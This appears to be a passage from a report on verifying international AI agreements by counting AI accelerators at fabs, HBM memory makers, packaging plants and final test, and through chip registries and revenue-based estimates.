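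Inspectors could learn a lot from four columns of the factory log: the machine, the time, the mask and the number of wafers exposed. The mask number matters most, because it identifies the product. A fab that falsified this log would have to make it agree with the record on every lithography machine. ASML could make falsification harder by having each machine add a cryptographic signature to its entries, so that later changes would be detectable.

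Counting total exposures without recording mask numbers would be a much weaker check, because fabs also use exposures to reprint faulty layers and run test wafers. If these made up 2% of exposures, as an illustration, the large fab above would have about 480,000 of them a year, nearly 40 times as many as the diversion of 32,000 dies needs.

### Making fine patterns without EUV

A fab can make some advanced chips with DUV machines alone by using multiple patterning, which splits one fine layer into several coarser exposures. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every other line, then does the same for the lines in between. If one immersion exposure can print 43-nanometer features, two can in principle print features of about 21 nanometers, and four about 11 nanometers, slightly finer than the 12 nanometers of a single EUV exposure.

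In another version, called self-aligned patterning, the fab prints a set of temporary lines and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the lines and keeps the film, which leaves two lines for each original. The fab can repeat the process to get four. This avoids the need to align two exposures perfectly, but it adds deposition and etching steps, and the fab usually needs more masks to cut the lines to length.

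TSMC's original 7-nanometer process worked this way, without EUV. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip in 2020, came from that process, so EUV is clearly not essential for a useful accelerator. Patel says all of China's 7-nanometer production uses ASML's DUV machines. The technique can reach somewhat below 7 nanometers, at rising cost.

Replacing EUV with DUV adds steps and ruins more dies because each EUV pass becomes several DUV passes. Suppose a fab replaces the 20 EUV passes on a 70-mask wafer with three DUV passes each. The wafer now needs 110 exposures instead of 70, and each extra exposure also requires coating, developing, etching and cleaning. If each one ruins one die in 200, the 40 extra exposures destroy about 18% of the dies. Alignment errors add to these losses. Patel puts the tolerable misalignment between layers at around 3 nanometers, about a seventh of the width of a 21-nanometer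 line.

These drawbacks do little to limit the number of wafers per machine. At an illustrative 250 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, an immersion machine makes about 164,000 passes a month. That is enough for the 60 replacement passes on each of about 2,700 wafers, slightly more than an EUV machine supports at Patel's figure for its speed. The wafers would contain fewer good dies, and probably slower ones, but a state that wanted accelerators badly enough could accept that. A fab that used immersion machines instead of EUV would not appear in a register of EUV machines.

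### Which other tools to count

ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025 and 374 in 2024, far exceeding its EUV sales. DUV machines print most layers in almost every kind of chip, including chips for cars and household electronics. About 95% of the lithography machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it plans to support a model from the early 1990s until at least 2035. Owners often sell machines they no longer need, and ASML itself sold 17 used ones in the first half of the year (ASML, 2026). A full DUV register would have to start with thousands of machines and follow them through several owners.

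Counting only immersion machines makes more sense, since older and simpler DUV types can't practically print the finest layers of a 7-nanometer chip. This would still be harder than counting EUV machines, because Nikon also makes immersion machines and many are already in China. China bought 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025 and 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Patel guesses that Chinese companies could be making about 100 DUV machines of their own each year by 2030.

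Etching and deposition tools are poor candidates for a worldwide count because several large companies sell them, and makers of solar panels and displays use similar equipment. TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Installed Base* (2026) estimates how many lithography, etching and deposition tools are in use from company data, modeling and interviews. Its estimates are good enough for a market forecast, but an inspector could not use them to determine whether a particular building has 20 etchers or 30.

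Inside a declared fab, however, the mix of tools can help show whether it makes more advanced chips than it claims. Multiple patterning needs an unusual amount of etching and deposition for each layer, so a fab that claims to make only simple chips should not need so much of that equipment. Inspection machines that search for the smallest defects would also be suspicious there. Inspectors could note these tools during a visit instead of tracking every one sold, and limit the serial-number register to EUV and immersion machines.

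## Counting high-bandwidth memory

Inspectors can check a count of logic dies against the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into the same accelerators. Nearly all large accelerators need several stacks of HBM, so the supply of stacks limits how many accelerators anyone can finish. This limit is much tighter than the one set by lithography machines, because HBM is scarce and has few other uses.

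### Why accelerators need it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. If the parameters take up M bytes and the memory delivers B bytes per second, each token of a single answer takes at least

t = M / B

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB per second, so reading the model takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed, so the logic die would be idle almost all the time, waiting for data.

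Operators reduce the waste by answering many users at once, because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. But an H100 has to process about 300 tokens per reading to keep its arithmetic units busy.

HBM is fast because it has so many connections. AMD's MI455X accelerator has a memory connection 24,576 bits wide, ServeTheHome reports, compared with 384 bits for a top gaming card from 2022. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stacks have to sit inside the package. Memory outside the package has roughly a tenth of the bandwidth (Patooghy 2025, *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*).

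### How a stack is made

The memory maker starts with wafers of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers) designed for stacking. It etches deep holes through the silicon and fills them with metal to form vertical connections. It then thins the wafers, cuts them into dies and bonds 8 or 12 dies into a stack. A base die at the bottom links the stack to the accelerator. The maker tests the finished stack, which is less than a millimeter tall, before shipping it.

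One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability

Y = yⁿ

At an illustrative yield of 99% per layer, 92% of 8-high stacks and 89% of 12-high stacks work. At 98% per layer, the share of working 12-high stacks drops to 78%.

A maker could therefore hide good stacks by reporting them as scrap, just as a fab could hide logic dies. If the true yield is 89% and the maker reports 85%, it can keep about 40,000 undeclared stacks from every million it builds. About a quarter of the declared rejects would then be good, so randomly re-testing rejects would expose the false reports here too.

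Some stacks that fail the maker's test may also be usable. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq et al., 2025) describes a system that moves all error correction from the memory to the chip that controls it. In tests on language models, the system kept 78% of its speed even with one bit in a thousand wrong, and the models lost only a little accuracy. This approach corrects scattered errors and would probably help less with a stack that has a broken connection. But someone short of memory might want these rejects, so inspectors should watch the maker destroy them.

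### From stacks to accelerators

The number of stacks varies widely between chips. AMD lists 12 for the MI455X. Nvidia gives a capacity of 288 GB for its Rubin GPU but no stack count. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives eight stacks, which fits Nvidia's figure of 12 chips in the package: two compute dies, two input-output dies and eight stacks. Google's TPU 8t has six stacks and its TPU 8i has eight, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists their capacities.

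| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth per second | Accelerators per million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB | 250,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 200,000 |
| Google TPU 8t | 6 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB | 167,000 |
| Google TPU 8i | 8 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB | 125,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB | 125,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB | 125,000 |
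| AMD MI455X | 12 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB | 83,000 |

If S is the number of stacks, and each accelerator uses at least k_min and at most k_max of them, the number of accelerators N lies in the range

S / k_max ≤ N ≤ S / k_min

A million stacks could thus be enough for 83,000 to 250,000 accelerators. The range widens whenever a designer uses more or fewer stacks per accelerator than all the others. AMD's previous generation had eight stacks, and without the MI455X the lower end would be 125,000.

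The range is even wider in computing power. A Rubin equals about 8.8 H100s by rated 8-bit speed, so a million stacks would provide 1.1 million H100-equivalents in Rubins but only 200,000 in H100s. To set an upper limit on hidden computing power, inspectors would have to assume that the stacks went into the most powerful accelerator they fit.

Knowing the generation of each stack narrows the estimate. HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the previous generation, HBM3E, so one can't simply replace the other. Of the accelerators in the table, only the Rubin and the MI455X use HBM4. A million HBM4 stacks would therefore be enough for 83,000 to 125,000 accelerators, or roughly 850,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Sales records would narrow the range further, since they show which designer bought the stacks.

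Inspectors should count memory stacks rather than gigabytes, because stacks vary in capacity. Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that Nvidia has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more 8-high HBM4 for its Rubin systems. Eight of these stacks hold 192 GB, while eight 12-high stacks made with the same DRAM dies hold 288 GB. An inspector who divided total gigabytes by 288 would miss a third of the accelerators built with eight 8-high stacks.

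A memory maker can also get more stacks from the same number of DRAM dies by making each stack shorter. Twelve million dies make one million 12-high stacks or 1.5 million 8-high ones. If the yield is 99% per layer, 886,000 of the 12-high stacks or 1.38 million of the 8-high stacks will work, so the shorter design gives 56% more working stacks. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the memory in each GPU and the number of GPUs that a designer can ship.

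A designer can also change the number of stacks late in development. Nvidia first announced Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, with 1 TB in 16 stacks, according to 财联社's *英伟达据称测试降配版Rubin Ultra GPU，HBM短缺下芯片厂商如何破局？* (2026). By June 2026, TrendForce expected 384 GB per GPU (*Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026), which eight stacks of 48 GB would provide. Inspectors would therefore need the stack count of each product as shipped and couldn't rely on announcements.

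### What the three makers produce

SK Hynix told investors on an October 2026 earnings call that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expected its new M15X fab to reach full output by the end of the year and planned to start production at its first fab in Yongin in 2027. HBM4 was about to overtake HBM3E in its shipments, and long-term contracts already covered more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). SK Hynix also plans to double its memory capacity over five years (권, 2026, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*).

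Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and still gets requests for more, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026). HBM4 brought in 60% of its HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Micron's head of operations said at a conference in May 2026 that the company had begun shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin systems in March, according to a summary by S&P Global (2026). Micron expected a new HBM assembly and test plant in Singapore to add to supply from 2027, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

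Company statements like these mostly cover contracts, shares and growth rates, so outsiders have to estimate the number of stacks. TrendForce (2025) forecast that makers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, or 3.75 billion GB. That would fill about 104 million stacks of 36 GB or 156 million of 24 GB. At 4 to 12 stacks per accelerator, this would be enough for 9 million to 39 million accelerators. The makers know exactly how many stacks they shipped, so an inspectorate with access to their records could use the actual number instead of an estimate.

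TrendForce expects HBM output, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. During a shortage, a buyer would quickly notice a missing delivery, but each diverted stack would also be more valuable.

### A count from different companies

HBM is useful for a second count because the companies that make it are separate from TSMC, which makes most of the logic dies. If a foundry hid logic dies from inspectors, someone would still have to obtain memory for them, and the memory maker's records would also have to be wrong. Samsung weakens this check because it makes HBM and also runs a foundry and packaging lines. A count of the three makers' current output would also miss China's own HBM production and stockpiles.

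HBM also has few uses outside AI. Epoch AI found that four AI chip designers took over 90% of it by value in 2025. Some of the rest goes into FPGAs, chips that customers can rewire for special tasks. *Benchmarking High Bandwidth Memory on FPGAs* (2020) measured about ten times as much bandwidth from the HBM on one such board as from two ordinary memory channels.

Scientific computing also uses high-bandwidth memory, but often in chips that can run AI too. AMD designed the MI430X for both scientific simulation and AI, and gave it up to 432 GB of HBM4. An inspector would have to count it as an accelerator however its buyer planned to use it.

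HBM4 makes the two counts somewhat less independent. In HBM3E, the base die does little more than pass signals through, and the memory maker can produce it on its own memory process. For HBM4, Samsung's foundry makes Samsung's base dies on a 4-nanometer process, SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, and Micron still makes its own.

Each HBM4 stack needs one base die, so the number of base dies the foundry ships is an upper limit on the number of stacks. An inspector could compare that limit with the memory maker's own count. But for SK Hynix's stacks, TSMC would now hold the records for the logic dies, the base dies and much of the packaging, so inspectors would need to keep taking the main HBM count at the memory maker and use TSMC's figure only as a check.

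The new base die also has room for other circuits. According to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), designers can use that room to move the memory controller into the stack or to do some of the computing there. If they move much of the computing, a rule that identifies accelerators by their large logic dies will start to miss some accelerators.

### Converted lines and recovered stacks

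Memory makers have far more ordinary DRAM capacity than HBM capacity, and they already move wafers between the two as prices change. TrendForce estimates that by the end of 2026 HBM will take up 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers but provide only 9% of their DRAM bits. An HBM wafer therefore yields about a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer.

Even a small secret conversion could matter. If the makers moved 1% of their ordinary wafers to HBM, they would raise HBM output by about 3.5%. On a base of 104 million stacks a year, that is roughly 3.7 million extra stacks, enough for more than 450,000 Rubins.

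A memory maker couldn't divert ordinary DRAM production to HBM by changing the paperwork alone. Ordinary DRAM dies have no vertical connections, so the fab would have to print a different design and etch holes for them. Someone would then have to thin the wafers, bond the dies and test the stacks on special equipment. Inspectors could watch the bonding lines, which are fewer than the DRAM lines and make an easily recognized product. An undeclared bonding line would still need a supply of base dies, and for HBM4 most of those come from a foundry.

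Another way to get stacks is to take them out of finished packages. A technician heats the package to melt the solder joints, lifts off the stack, cleans it and fits it with new solder. This is delicate work, because manufacturers fill the gaps around the joints with hard resin and heat can damage the memory. Removal would be much easier if the package were built for it, with weak solder and no resin. Such a package could cross a border as an ordinary product even though its only purpose was to carry the memory.

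Recovering stacks doesn't create new ones, so a worldwide stack count stays correct. But inspectors could underestimate the number of accelerators if they subtract the stacks in FPGAs and other chips that don't count as accelerators, or write off an accelerator after seeing only its logic die crushed. For example, 1,000 scrapped MI455Xs contain 12,000 stacks. If 70% survived removal, they would supply 1,050 new accelerators with eight stacks each. A certificate of destruction should therefore cover the memory too, and inspectors should open a few of the packages that a seller declares as non-AI products.

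### Accelerators without HBM

An HBM count misses any accelerator that uses another kind of memory. The main alternatives are GDDR (used in gaming cards), LPDDR (developed for phones) and SRAM (built into the logic die). The table shows how chips with each kind of memory would handle the 70 GB model, assuming that they share the reading perfectly and lose no time passing results between them. The figures for Groq 3, an SRAM chip that Nvidia sells for running models, come from Hashrate Index's *nvidia vera rubin nvl72 specs breakdown*.

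| Product | Memory per chip | Bandwidth per chip, per second | Chips needed to hold the model | Shortest time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 TB | 1 | 3.6 ms |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 TB | 1 | 21 ms |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB GDDR6X | 1.0 TB | 3 | 23 ms |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop computer | 128 GB LPDDR5X | 0.27 TB | 1 | 256 ms |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 80 TB | 140 | 0.006 ms |

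LPDDR is cheap and holds a lot of data, but it is slow. The DGX Spark, which uses LPDDR, can store the whole model but would generate only about four tokens a second. One patient user could tolerate that speed, but it would be useless for a large service.

SRAM, by contrast, is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space, because each bit typically needs six transistors, where DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. In practice, passing results among 140 chips would take much longer than the 0.006 milliseconds in the table. Nvidia sells racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside Rubin racks, and says the combination can process up to 35 times as much per megawatt on models with a trillion parameters. Someone who avoided HBM by relying on SRAM alone would need far more logic silicon, which would show up in the count at the fab.

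GDDR is the most serious alternative to HBM. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s, and three RTX 4090s also come close to one H100 in memory bandwidth. The gaming cards' main handicap is that they lack the fast direct links that join H100s in a server. Large models have to run on many chips at once, so slow links greatly reduce performance. A company that designed its own GDDR accelerator could add better links, but each chip would still have less memory bandwidth than one with HBM.

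Losing bandwidth matters least when a chip can work on thousands of tokens at once, because it then gets more use out of each read from memory. Chips can do this when a model reads a long prompt and during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Google's designs fit this pattern. The TPU 8i, built mainly for running models, has about 64% more memory bandwidth per unit of computing speed than the TPU 8t, built for training. But Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes many answers and learns from the results. A developer without HBM could therefore pretrain a model with a moderate loss of speed, but would lose more in reinforcement learning and in serving users.

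The HBM count is least reliable for pretraining, which is a problem for an agreement that limits large training runs. Counting GDDR and LPDDR as well would not help much, since they go into huge numbers of game consoles, laptops and phones. Inspectors would have to find accelerators without HBM by their logic dies, and the definition of an AI chip would have to include them.

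## Packaging and final test, where chips get an identity

An inspector who knows how many logic dies and memory stacks exist can only estimate how many accelerators they became, because designers combine the two in different proportions. At the packaging plant, the inspector can count the accelerators directly. Manufacturers also measure each accelerator's performance there and can give it an identity that someone can check years later.

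### How the package comes together

A CoWoS line starts with the interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The packager makes many interposers side by side on a 300 mm wafer. Machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and solder them on with thousands of microscopic bumps. The packager then fills the gaps with resin, saws the wafer into individual assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to solder to an ordinary circuit board.

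TSMC offers three kinds of interposer. CoWoS-S uses one piece of silicon, CoWoS-R uses layers of wiring, and CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges to those layers where neighboring dies need the densest connections. The H100 uses CoWoS-S. According to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, the later B200 has two GPU dies and eight HBM stacks on CoWoS-L, and was Nvidia's first design with bridges. Intel's competing method, EMIB, puts the bridges in the substrate and needs no interposer, as *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) explains. Inspectors who counted only interposer wafers would miss every accelerator that uses EMIB.

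Packaging joins the parts with solder and resin into a single object that an inspector can count, even if the designer split the logic into several small dies.

Inspectors still have to check what is inside. SemiAnalysis explains that the H100 has room for six HBM stacks, but the main server version has five, plus a piece of dummy silicon for structural support. TechSearch International (2025), a packaging consultancy, lists six stacks for the same GPU. Someone looking at an opened package could easily count six too, but an electrical test would find five.

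Packages also vary widely in size, so inspectors would still have to convert their count into H100-equivalents. Cerebras makes an AI chip as large as a wafer by running wires across the borders between neighboring exposures, and Tesla's Dojo joins 25 dies of 645 mm² on one wafer-sized base, according to *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026). One Dojo unit has about 20 times as much logic silicon as an H100.

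### Fewer accelerators per wafer

Packagers state their capacity in interposer wafers per month. To convert that figure into a number of accelerators, an inspector has to know the size of the interposer, which the industry measures in reticles. One reticle is the area of a full lithography field, 858 mm².

Nvidia's Rubin is a 5.5-reticle design, which makes its interposer about 4,719 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², equal to about 15 interposers, but fewer fit because large rectangles leave unused space in a circle. If the interposers were square, each would be 68.7 mm wide and only ten would fit, in rows of three, four and three. TrendForce (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, gives a lower figure of seven, or in some cases four. Interposers need gaps between them and a margin at the wafer's edge, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

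The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, assuming square interposers with no gaps between them. The last column is for a square panel 310 mm wide, a format TSMC is developing to replace round wafers.

| Interposer size | Status at TSMC | Area | Fit on a 300 mm wafer | Fit on a 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | In production since 2024 | 3,003 mm² | 17 | 25 |
| 5.5 reticles | Mass production from 2026 | 4,719 mm² | 10 | 16 |
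| 9.5 reticles | In development | 8,151 mm² | 5 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | Planned for 2028 | 12,012 mm² | 3 | 4 |

The 14-reticle version will have room for 20 HBM stacks, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). A plant that moved from 3.5 to 9.5 reticles could process the same number of wafers and make 70% fewer accelerators, yet ship more total computing power.

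Panels will change the conversion again. TrendForce reports that a 600 mm panel uses about 87% of its area, compared with 57% for a round wafer. TSMC is aiming for pilot production in mid-2027. DIGITIMES reports that ASE first planned 600 mm panels for its new line in Kaohsiung, then switched to 310 mm to match TSMC. The display maker Innolux uses 700 mm panels, which have five times the area of 310 mm panels. Inspectors can avoid all these conversions by counting finished packages.

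### Who packages AI chips

TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and contract packagers could add 50,000–60,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). TSMC would then have about 70% of the total.

If TSMC used 130,000 wafers a month only for Rubins, at seven per wafer, it would make about 11 million a year and need 87 million HBM stacks. That is somewhat less than the 104–156 million stacks implied by the forecast of HBM output for 2026, so the two estimates are at least compatible. Diverting 1% of those wafers would yield 9,100 Rubins a month, equal to about 80,000 H100s.

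Packaging is still scarce. TSMC's chief executive told investors in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed alternatives such as EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's method (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). CoWoS was still in short supply in September (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). TSMC plans to double its capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). The equipment for this expansion takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026).

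Advanced packaging is spreading to new places and other companies. TSMC is turning a small city in southern Taiwan into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*), and it plans packaging plants in Arizona. Nvidia and large cloud companies are turning to Amkor and to UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, for extra capacity. ASE, Samsung and Intel have their own packaging lines. Intel's EMIB-T reportedly has a yield of about 90%, while TSMC puts the yield of its 5.5-reticle CoWoS above 98%, according to Chang and Chao.

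Packaging is becoming less useful as a chokepoint for export controls, which work best when one company can turn a buyer away. Inspectors instead need access to every plant, which is still manageable with half a dozen companies if all of them and their governments agree. The end of the shortage might matter more than the number of companies, because a plant with idle machines could run an undeclared batch without delaying any customer's order.

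### What the final test shows

After assembly, a machine presses the package into a socket, powers it up and runs test programs at several voltages and temperatures. The tests measure how fast the logic runs and how much power it draws, and show which processor blocks work and whether every HBM stack responds. Contractors such as Taiwan's King Yuan Electronics do much of this testing, so a package may move to another site before anyone knows whether it works.

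Manufacturers use the test results to sort packages into different products, which is called binning. An H100 package with 120 good processor blocks has too few for the main server version, which needs 132, but it can still become a plug-in card, which needs only 114. The manufacturer turns off the unused blocks by blowing fuses, which are microscopic conductors in the die that a current can break and that are practically impossible to repair. An inspector can read the fuses to identify the product even if the label on the lid is wrong.

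Software limits are less permanent than fuses. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the cryptocurrency-mining limit on its RTX 3060 gaming cards. Manufacturers also slow down some chips to meet export rules. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, is based on the H100's design but is rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's speed. Before inspectors count such a chip as 0.15 H100-equivalents, they should confirm that fuses enforce the limit.

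Rejected packages need closer control than rejected dies because each package can contain eight good HBM stacks. For every million Rubin-sized packages a plant starts, a 98% yield leaves 20,000 rejects and a 90% yield leaves 100,000. Some rejects will still work as slower accelerators. Inspectors can re-test a random sample, as they would at the fab, and watch the plant destroy the rest, including the memory.

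US export rules already give packagers a role in checking what a chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to packaging and test companies as well as foundries. The bureau says an exporter can avoid the broader license requirement if an approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors in the final chip. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the basic limit is 30 billion transistors, and for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has 80 billion. The limit applies to the whole package, so a designer can't get around it by using many small dies.

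### Serial numbers, keys and fingerprints

The simplest identity is a serial number on the lid, but anyone with an engraving laser can change it. A number in the chip's fuses is harder to alter. Many chipmakers already write one when they test the wafer, recording the lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. HBM stacks have serial numbers that a tester can read electronically. At final test, a manufacturer can link each package to its dies and stacks, and inspectors can look these up in the records of the fab and the memory maker. If the records list the same stack in two packages, either someone has recovered it from the first or one of the records is false.

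A factory that secretly makes extra chips can fuse them with the same numbers as declared ones. A private key offers better protection. Each H100 has one in its fuses, which lets cloud customers confirm that they are using a genuine Nvidia GPU. An inspector could send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with its private key, and check the signature against the matching public key on file. The number is different every time, so a cheat could not reuse recorded answers. However, whoever creates the key at the factory could keep a copy. It would be safer for the chip to generate its own key during a test that inspectors watched.

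Inspectors could also identify a chip by a physical fingerprint, which relies on random differences that the manufacturer cannot control. When a chip powers up, each cell of its SRAM tends to settle at 0 or 1 because of tiny mismatches between its transistors. Suppose an inspector reads 1,000 cells and 10% of them change between readings. The right chip will differ from its record in about 100 cells, and a wrong one in about 500. If the inspector accepts any chip that differs in fewer than 250 cells, rejecting the right chip or accepting a wrong one would require a deviation of more than 15 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice. A counterfeit could send a stored copy of another chip's pattern, so designers usually keep the pattern inside the chip and derive a secret key from it.

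### From production count to ownership registry

A registry can list each package that passes the final test, along with its identity, performance and holder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners register their chips' locations and update the entry at every sale, and rates this as highly feasible in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers a registry feasible in the near term, and compares it to the accounts nuclear plants keep of their material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start with a registry like the one Sastry and colleagues proposed, then add a documented chain of custody and random audits.

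The registry should start at the tester rather than at the first sale, because finished chips can wait months to be sold. When Epoch AI works backward from sales to the wafers and memory consumed, it has to allow for manufacturing delays and adjust for changes in the stocks of chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet booked as revenue. A registry that began at the tester would give inspectors a record of those chips, and the warehouse or board maker holding them would have to account for any that went missing.

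TSMC has its own commercial reasons to follow chips further. Its chief executive told investors in July that the company checks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in inventory.

Some customers take wafers or bare dies and have another company package them. Each of these dies needs a provisional entry, listed by wafer and position number, that stays open until a declared packager reports using or destroying the die. If the dies go to a plant that inspectors can't visit, as those Huawei obtained through Sophgo presumably did, it is safest to assume that every one ended up in a working accelerator.

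Once registered, a chip is hard to pass off as a weaker product, since an inspector can read its fuses or run a short speed test. Copied identities are harder to catch, because each chip looks legitimate on its own. Suppose an owner copies the identity numbers of 1,000 declared chips onto 1,000 undeclared ones, and inspectors check a random 10% of all chips, including the copies. They have a 1% chance of checking both chips in any given pair, so they would expect to find about ten pairs, and the chance of finding none is about one in 23,000. They would have to make the checks close together in time, or the owner could carry one chip from site to site. This method fails if the copies are in a building that inspectors don't know about, but the owner wouldn't need false identities there.

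### Counting here or at the fab

At final test, inspectors get exact numbers of accelerators with measured speeds, whereas at the fab they get only an upper limit on the number of usable dies. But final test takes place at more sites, and inspectors there see only what arrives. Dies may travel a long way before packaging. AsiaAI.FYI notes that some wafers from TSMC's Arizona fabs still have to go to Taiwan to be packaged. Dies that someone removes on the way, or reports as broken during assembly, never get a package identity, so even a perfect count at final test would miss them. Inspectors would notice the loss only by comparing that count with one taken at the fab.

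Anyone who took the dies would still need HBM and a packaging line. But interposer wiring is coarse enough for older lithography machines to make, so a small secret packaging line would be much easier to build than a secret leading-edge fab.

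## What is reported today and who would have to grant access

No inspectorate counts AI chips at the fab or at final test today. The manufacturers keep exact records but publish very little, so outsiders mostly estimate chip counts from financial figures.

### Dividing revenue by price

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. For Nvidia, it takes the company's revenue from AI computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides by an estimated price. If R is the revenue from a model and p is its average price, the number sold is

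N = R / p

The price is the weakest input because Nvidia rarely discloses it. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory. At $30,000 each, that is 4.2 million GPUs, and at $25,000 it is 5 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million for $100 billion, excluding China, but both figures look rounded.

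Huang also said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell. He was counting dies, and each package has two, so he meant 3 million packages. Epoch knows Nvidia's sales better than any other company's, but its model gives 2.54 million packages, about 15% less. The difference of 460,000 packages is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which is more than Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit of about a million chips for a hidden cluster.

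Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue from making them and estimates their price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines other analysts' estimates. The table adds up the quarterly figures in Epoch's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which date from January 2026. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that seems to use a later edition of the same data.

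| Designer | H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 | Sold in the last quarter of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 2.96 million | Reported revenue, estimated prices |
| Google | 2.8 million | 976,000 | Broadcom's revenue, estimated costs |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 221,000 | One company disclosure, data centers, analysts |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 226,000 | Reported revenue, estimated prices |
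| Huawei | 0.6 million | 132,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| Total | 16.5 million | 4.5 million | |

The two columns add up to 21 million, close to the roughly 20 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The Nvidia data start in 2022, but those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024. Amazon's figure for the last quarter was 388,000 in the January table and is 43% lower in the later one.

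Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals for many of its estimates, and the upper bound is usually about twice the lower bound. Nvidia's intervals are narrower, such as 461,000 to 638,000 units for its B300 GPU in the third quarter of 2025. The interval for Google's TPU v7, which was just entering production then, is wider, at 24,000 to 78,000 units. Epoch warns readers not to take Huawei's intervals too literally. Adding up many quarters doesn't necessarily make the total more accurate, because an error in a chip's assumed price affects every quarter in the same direction.

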